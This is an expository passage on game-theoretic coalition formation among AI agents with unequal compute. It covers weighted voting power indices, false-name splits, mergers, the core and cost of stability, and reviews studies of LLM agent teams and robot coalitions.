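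Aziz and colleagues worked out the most that an agent can gain or lose. If an agent has an index of φ in a game with n agents, and its two names have φ′ and φ″ after the split, then

2φ/(n + 1) ≤ φ′ + φ″ ≤ 2nφ/(n + 1)

The total can never quite double, but it can fall to a small fraction of its original value. With four agents, the lower limit is two fifths of that value and the upper limit is eight fifths.

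D can reach either limit, depending on the quota, by splitting into two names with weights 8 and 7. Before the split, all four agents are necessary at any quota from 86 to 100, so D's index is 1/4. At a quota of 100 (unanimity), both of D's names are necessary after the split, so each of the five names gets 1/5 and D's total rises to 2/5. At a quota of 90, A, B and C need only one of D's names, and D's total falls to 1/10.

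Splitting into more identities doesn't always increase an agent's total power. In one of Aziz and colleagues' examples, two agents have 5 units each and the quota is 6. If one of them splits in two, its total power rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but if it splits into five single units, the total falls to 1/6. The effect also depends on the power index used. When one agent has 2 units, four others have 1 each and the quota is 5, splitting the larger agent into single units lowers its Shapley–Shubik total from 2/5 to 1/3 but raises its normalized Banzhaf total from 5/17 to 1/3.

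Finding out whether any profitable split exists is NP-hard for both indices, so no known method can do it quickly for every set of weights. This difficulty offers only limited protection against such splits. Aziz and colleagues generated random games with 5 to 24 agents and tried every way to divide an agent's weight into two whole numbers. In each of their settings, this search found a profitable split in more than 95 per cent of games under Shapley–Shubik and more than 92 per cent under Banzhaf.

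Most individual splits were harmful, so an agent that divided its weight carelessly would probably lose. The high success rate may also be partly due to the generated games, in which the weights were fairly similar and the quota could fall anywhere between zero and the total.

A platform can remove this incentive by dividing a coalition's prize in proportion to compute. Two names with 21 and 20 units then get the same total as one name with 41.

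### Mergers and copies

If B and C merge at a quota of 51, the new agent has 44 units. Any two of the three agents can then win, so each has an index of 1/3. B and C already had 1/3 between them before the merger, so they gain nothing and must still agree on how to divide that share. A drops from 1/2 to 1/3, and all of its loss goes to D, which rises from 1/6 to 1/3 although it took no part in the merger.

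In a takeover, unlike a merger, the buyer keeps the whole payoff. Taking over another agent never lowers the buyer's Shapley–Shubik index, but it can lower its Banzhaf index. Aziz and colleagues give an example with a quota of 11 and seven agents, whose weights are 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. When the largest agent takes over one of the smallest, its normalized Banzhaf index falls from 47.8 to 47.2 per cent.

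Copying an AI agent can split its weight or increase it. If A starts a second copy of its program on the same 41 units, the two copies have to share those units, so the calculation is the same as for false names. If every agent has one vote regardless of compute, each copy adds a vote, and whoever can run the most copies gains control.

Starting a copy can reduce an agent's voting power even when the copy brings its own hardware. Suppose D starts a copy with another 15 units, so a decision needs more than half of the new total of 115. A and one of the D agents together have only 56 units, which is no longer enough. The two D agents have a combined Shapley–Shubik index of 2/15, down from the 1/6 that D had with half the compute. If D had kept all 30 units as a single agent, its index would have stayed at 1/6.

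In large groups, it is extremely hard to work out which newcomers would shift an agent's power in a desired direction. *Control by Adding Players* (2024) places this problem among the hardest in the class NP^PP, which contains every problem in NP and probably many harder ones.

### Finding the next change

Most small changes in compute don't affect which coalitions can win, so there is little point in recalculating everything after each one. Elkind and colleagues use this fact in their model of dynamic weighted voting games, where the quota and every weight are functions of time. They call the moments when an agent's power can change "phase transitions". Power stays constant between transitions, so it is enough to check each transition and one point in each interval between them.

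A transition can last for a single instant. In one of their examples, three agents have weights of 2t, 3 − t and 1 at time t, and the quota is 3. At exactly t = 1, the weights are 2, 2 and 1, so any two agents can win and the third agent's Shapley value is 1/3. Just before and just after, its value is 1/6, so checking only at those times would miss the brief increase.

Elkind and colleagues applied their method to the Council of the European Union, where a proposal needs the support of 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. They extended recent population trends by 50 years from 2012 and found tens of thousands of transitions. Ireland's power rose by about 39 per cent, while Germany's fell by about 22 per cent and dropped below France's. The forecast's 27 members included the United Kingdom, whose later departure could not have been predicted from population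 trends.

For groups with so many transitions, their algorithm can more usefully check whether an agent's power stays within chosen limits throughout a period. But the weights in their model follow a known path whoever wins. When agents reinvest their gains, the path depends on which coalition wins each round, and four possible winning coalitions per round give 64 sequences after three rounds.

A practical check is to find where the result first changes as the weights shift in each likely way. When winning requires more than half of the current total weight, every winning coalition outweighs the agents outside it, so the difference in weight between the two sides shows how close the result is to changing.

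| Winning side | Other side | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A and D, 56 | B and C, 44 | 12 |
| B, C and D, 59 | A, 41 | 18 |
| A and C, 61 | B and D, 39 | 22 |
| A and B, 65 | C and D, 35 | 30 |

Gains and losses that add up to less than 12 units can't change which coalitions win. A transfer counts twice because it weakens one side and strengthens the other, so D could close the smallest gap by giving 6 units to B.

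The next step is to divide each gap by the speed at which it is closing. If B, C and D keep winning and share equally, B and C together gain 13.33 units per round while A and D together gain 6.67. The gap of 12 closes after 1.8 rounds, so D loses its influence in the second round. If A and D keep winning and split 2:1, the gap of 18 between A and the other three combined closes at the same speed, after 2.7 rounds. When a gap closes, the minimal winning coalitions, power indices and likely shares all need updating. A split, merger or new arrival requires a new list of coalitions immediately, even if the total compute is the same.

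A change in weights matters when it moves a coalition across the fixed quota of 51. Together, A and D have 5 units to spare, and B and C are 7 short. The smallest change that matters is therefore a loss of 6 whole units by A or D, and the next smallest is a gain of 7 by B or C.

Forecasts that depend on the weights themselves need closer attention. For example, if A gains four units, Gamson's prediction reverses, even though the same coalitions can still win.

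## Checking whether a larger coalition creates more value

Most of the predictions so far assume that the winners divide a fixed prize, so each extra partner leaves less for the others. But if A, B, C and D run a job that produces more with more compute, a new partner may add as much as it receives. The agents may then have no reason to leave anyone out.

### Divisions that no subgroup can improve on

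The core is the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on by leaving. Let v(S) be what coalition S can produce by itself and p(S) the total that its members receive. If N is the group of all agents, a division is in the core when

p(N) = v(N), and p(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S

If some coalition received less than it could produce by itself, its members could leave, share the difference and all be better off.

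With a fixed prize of 1 and a quota of 51, the core is empty. A and B can win without the others, so they must receive the whole prize, which leaves nothing for C and D. A and C can also win, so B must get nothing either. A would then get everything, but B, C and D can win without A, so they would leave.

The same is true of any game with a fixed prize and no veto agent, as Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009) explain in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*. If there are veto agents, the core consists of every division that gives them the whole prize. At a quota of 60, A must therefore get everything. At 77, A and B can split the prize any way they like. From 86 up, all four agents have a veto, so any division is in the core.

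Agents can still form a coalition when the core is empty. But unless something enforces the deal, a better offer can always break it up, as when C and D each offered A more than the half it was getting with B.

An outside party, such as a platform operator, might want all four agents to work together anyway. Bachrach and colleagues call the smallest subsidy that would achieve this the cost of stability. Here it is two thirds of the prize. AB, AC, AD and BCD must each receive at least 1. Adding the first three conditions and twice the fourth counts every agent three times, so the total payment must be at least 5/3. Paying A 2/3 and the others 1/3 each meets all four conditions with a total of exactly 5/3, which is 2/3 more than the prize of 1.

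Four agents with 25 units each would need only a third of the prize as a subsidy. Finding the smallest total payment can be slow in large groups, but Bachrach and colleagues give a simple rule that never requires more than twice that amount. Each agent receives its weight divided by the quota, up to a maximum of 1. In the earlier example, the payments total 100/51, or 1.96 times the prize, compared with a minimum of 1.67.

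### A prize that grows with compute

Now suppose a winning coalition produces one unit of value for each unit of compute it pools, and a losing coalition produces nothing. Together, all four agents produce 100 units of value. If each agent receives one unit of value for each unit of compute it contributes, A gets 41, B 24, C 20 and D 15.

This division is in the core because any winning coalition that left would produce exactly what its members already receive, and any losing coalition would produce nothing. For example, A and D receive a combined 56 in the full group and would produce 56 by themselves.

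It is also the only division in the core. Any three of the agents can win, so no agent can receive more than it adds to the other three. B, C and D produce 59 without A, which limits A to 41. The same reasoning limits B to 24, C to 20 and D to 15. These limits add up to exactly 100, so each agent must receive its full amount.

A then gains nothing from being the apex agent. It can still win with any one partner, but it gets 41 whoever joins, so Gamson's reason for choosing D disappears. The Shapley value, calculated here from the amounts produced instead of wins and losses, gives A 45.5, B 20.3, C 18.3 and D 15.8. Dividing the total this way would break up the group, because B, C and D would receive 54.5 between them but could produce 59 without A.

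No winning coalition gains or loses by leaving, so a small change in how value grows can decide whether the group holds together. Comparing how much each coalition produces per unit of compute shows whether it will.

If no winning coalition produces more per unit of compute than the full group, paying agents in proportion to their compute is in the core. If every group of three produces more per unit than all four agents together, the core is empty. Each agent belongs to three of the four possible groups of three, so the payments to these groups add up to three times the full group's output. But the amounts the groups could each produce on their own add up to more than that, so at least one group would do better by leaving.

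If a job rewards scale, a winning coalition's value might be the square of its compute divided by 100. All four agents together still produce 100, but A and D alone produce only 31. The core then contains many divisions, including an equal split of 25 each. The weaker agents might still get less than an equal share, especially if they also bargain less well, as Zhang and colleagues' games suggest.

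Coordination costs have the opposite effect. Suppose each pair of members uses up one unit of value in exchanging data. Two agents then lose one unit, three lose three, and four lose six. The full group produces 94, more than any smaller coalition, but A now adds only 38 to the others, B 21, C 17 and D 12. Paying any agent more than it adds gives the other three a reason to leave. These limits total 88, so the group cannot pay out all 94 and stay together. The core is empty however small the cost per pair, but when that cost is small, so is the subsidy needed to keep everyone together. In this case it is 3 units.

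### Whether extra agents add their full share

Compute often adds less than its full amount because some steps have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, gives the speed of a job on n equal processors relative to one:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Here s is the share of the work that must be done in sequence. Suppose s is 5 per cent and each unit of compute is one processor. A and D run the job 14.9 times as fast as a single processor would, and all four agents run it 16.8 times as fast. Adding B and C increases compute by 79 per cent but speed by only 13 per cent. If the agents earn money in proportion to speed, every group of three earns more per unit of compute than the full group, so the core is empty.

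*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested this idea by varying how much the subtasks depended on one another. Teams gained most when the subtasks were independent and almost nothing when each had to wait for the one before. *SquidAgent* (2026) reports that running agents in parallel can even be slower than running one agent.

The quality of the work follows a similar pattern. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, keeping total compute the same. On financial analysis, which the agents could divide into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than one agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than one agent. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the teams using part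 of their limited compute for coordination, which left less for reasoning about the plan.

Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent could already solve more than 45 per cent of a task. This threshold is only a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explained about 37 per cent of the variation in performance. The comparison tests only the effect of dividing a fixed amount of compute, so a partner that brings its own compute could still improve the result, even on a task where dividing a fixed amount does harm.

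Adding agents can raise total output while making each one less useful. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that most models completed more tasks in total when the group grew from 10 agents to 20. But on the paper's efficiency measure, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 99.8 to 73.2 per cent and o3-mini from 95.4 to 46.8 per cent.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) measured resource use instead. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications and counted the tokens (pieces of text) that the models processed. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members and then rose, while the total kept growing. Eight isn't necessarily the best team size, because an agent can also use fewer tokens by doing less work.

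### Several teams at once

When each task needs less than half of the total compute, two teams may succeed at the same time. A coalition of everyone would then complete one task with compute that could have completed two. *Coalition Structures in Weighted Voting Games* (Elkind, Chalkiadakis and Jennings, 2008) extends the core to such cases. An outcome specifies how the agents split into teams and how each team divides its prize among its members. It is stable if the members of every coalition able to complete a task already earn at least one full prize in total, even if they earn it in different teams.

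The table applies this test to A, B, C and D, assuming there are enough tasks for every team and each task pays a prize of 1.

| Units each task needs | Teams that can succeed together | Stable division of the prizes |
|---|---|---|
| 45 to 50 | Only one team can succeed | None |
| 42 to 44 | AD and BC | D gets no more than B and no more than C |
| 40 to 41 | A alone, and BC | B and C can split their prize in any way |
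| 36 to 39 | A alone, and BC or BD | B takes its team's whole prize |
| 25 to 35 | A alone, and any two of the others | None |

In the 42-to-44 case, all four agents have work and neither team risks losing a member. D can get up to half of the prize it shares with A. If D asked for more than B was getting, A and B could leave their teams and do better together.

A lower requirement doesn't always help the smaller agents. At 40 units, A no longer needs D, and neither do B and C. From 36 to 39, C and D can each complete a task with B but not with each other, so they compete for B until it gets the whole prize. From 25 to 35, any two of B, C and D can succeed, so the one left out can always tempt one of the partners away.

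Elkind and colleagues proved that a stable outcome always exists if the agents can divide into teams that each have exactly the weight a task needs. In one of their examples, agents have weights of 1, 1 and 2, and each task needs a weight of 2. The heavy agent completes one task alone and keeps the whole prize, while the two light agents complete another together and share its prize. With five equal agents and tasks that each need any two of them, no outcome is stable because one agent is always left over.

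Allowing several teams doesn't help if a task needs more than half of the total weight, because only one team can win. The four agents therefore still have no stable division at a quota of 51. Checking for stability is also harder when several teams can succeed. Elkind and colleagues showed that deciding whether any stable outcome exists is then NP-hard, whereas with one winning coalition it is enough to look for a veto agent.

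### Small teams that exclude no one

Robots searching an area also form minimal winning coalitions. The aim, according to *Multi-Robot Coalition Formation for Distributed Area Coverage* (Cheng, 2011), is to avoid covering the same ground repeatedly and wasting time or energy, which is unrelated to Riker's size principle. The work used small robots with slow processors and little memory, both in simulation and as physical machines.

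In Dasgupta and Cheng's *Robust Multi-robot Team Formations Using Weighted Voting Games* (2013), robots move in formation, and a team that meets an obstacle may have to split up or merge with another team. The robots make this decision from local measurements, without a map of the obstacles or a count of all the other robots.

In one version of the method, a robot's weight reflects how well it can cover ground, and an algorithm looks for the best minimal winning coalition. A robot that this team doesn't need can search elsewhere. It loses nothing by being left out, because all the robots share the same goal and have no prize to divide. Cheng and Dasgupta (2008), in *Coalition game-based distributed coverage of unknown environments by robot swarms*, also let teams exchange members to make the search more efficient.

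In a vote or a large computation, the rules or the task usually set the quota. In *Adaptive Multi-Robot Team Reconfiguration Using a Policy-Reuse Reinforcement Learning Approach*, Dasgupta, Cheng and Banerjee (2011) instead adjusted it to control team size. Their robots learned which quota suited their surroundings, and this improved coverage by 5 to 10 per cent in simulation.

A group of AI agents that keeps its coalitions small may therefore be saving effort rather than keeping a prize from rivals. One way to tell is to track the agents left out. If they do other useful work and the group's total output rises, the small coalitions aren't evidence for Riker's theory.

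### Language models choosing their own teams

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu had six agents sort themselves into teams to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. The agents were two copies each of GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3, all 2024 models. In each round, the agents considered whether to stay or move, and one of them could switch teams. The process ended when no agent preferred to move or after 30 rounds.

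The researchers ran 2,400 of these episodes, 400 for each of six methods. With standard prompts, 41.8 per cent of episodes ended in a stable arrangement. General instructions to reason step by step raised this to 58.4 per cent. The researchers' own prompt raised it to 73.2 per cent by having agents compare the members' skills, estimate each team's performance and consider the cost of coordination. Teams formed with this prompt had 2.1 members on average. The share of its episodes that ended in a stable arrangement fell from 82.3 per cent with four agents to 57.2 per cent with ten.

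These figures measure whether agents said they wanted to move, which isn't the same as whether moving would have helped them. The model gives each coalition a value of

v(S) = c(S) − 0.15 × |S|^1.3

c(S) is the average, across all skills, of the highest score any member has in each skill. The second term is the coordination penalty, which grows faster than the number of members. Each member receives an equal share, v(S)/|S|.

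By this formula, the three specialists in the paper's example should have worked alone. Alone they get 0.31, 0.30 and 0.34, while the first two get 0.10 each as a pair, and each agent gets 0.02 if all three work together. The paper compares the pair with the group of three to show that a larger team can be worse, but it doesn't give the values for working alone.

The six agents in the experiment had more similar skills, so they had even less to gain from teaming up. Based on their published scores, each agent gets between 0.51 and 0.57 alone and at most 0.19 in any pair. Under the formula, the only stable arrangement is for all six to work separately. An agent in any team could do better by leaving, even if it said it wanted to stay.

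The agents don't seem to have followed the formula. In one sample of reasoning, an agent estimated the performance of two teams at 0.42 and 0.51 and their coordination costs at 0.44 and 0.64. Subtracting the costs would have made both values negative, but the agent still expected to gain 0.14 from one team and 0.13 from the other.

The paper acknowledges that its guarantee of stability doesn't apply to these agents either. The guarantee requires an agent's margin of error in comparing teams to be less than half the smallest difference between the teams' values. The paper puts that limit at about 0.04 and the agents' margins at 0.14 to 0.22. The real limit seems to be even lower, because by the formula the first GPT-4 agent gets 0.182 in a pair with the other GPT-4 agent and 0.185 with one of the Claude-3 agents, a difference of about 0.003.

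A second result replaces the guarantee with a minimum probability of stability, which the paper puts at 35 per cent. The observed rate, 73.2 per cent, is well above this. But the calculation of the minimum uses a factor of 0.90 that came from the experiment. The theory alone supports a value of only 0.38 for this factor, which lowers the minimum to about 14 per cent. The observed rate therefore supports the theory only weakly.

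The experiment does show that structured prompts can help language models settle on teams. With the researchers' prompt, agents gave the same answer to a repeated question more often, and accuracy rose from 72 to 81 per cent. Mixed teams were also more accurate than teams built from a single model, which scored 68 to 76 per cent. This suggests that combining different skills had some value, even though the formula subtracts more for coordination than it adds for combined skills. However, none of the six methods had every agent answer alone, so it is unclear whether forming teams was worthwhile.

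The paper's appendix has a simpler case that matters more for agents with unequal resources. A strong agent with a score of 1 gets 0.85 alone, and a weak one with a score of 0.4 gets 0.25. Together they get 0.32 each, so the weak agent gains by joining and the strong one gains by leaving. If agents can join a team without permission, the weak one will keep following the strong one, and no arrangement is stable. Dividing the total unequally wouldn't keep them together, because they produce 1.10 separately and only 0.63 together.

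### Features that favor small or large coalitions

| Feature of the task | Favors small coalitions | Favors large coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | A fixed prize | Payment that rises at least in proportion to compute |
| Order of the work | Each step depends on the one before | Many parts can run at the same time |
| Skills | One agent has all the skills needed | Agents have different skills that the task needs |
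| Communication | Every member must keep in touch with every other | Members can work separately with little contact |
| Number of tasks | Several tasks that small teams can complete | One task that needs most of the compute |
| Performance of one agent | Already good | Poor, with room for others to improve it |

These features can support different conclusions. A job might consist of many independent parts but pay a fixed fee. A larger coalition would finish it sooner, which benefits the client, but A and D would earn more by doing it without B and C. The client could change this by paying more for faster work. All four might then stay together, depending on how much the payment rose with each agent's compute.

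Measuring what every coalition produces is practical with only four agents. Comparing each group of three with the full group is a good place to start. Suppose the full group produces 100 and B, C and D produce 70 without A. A then adds only 30. If it insists on 41 for its 41 units, the other three will do better without it.
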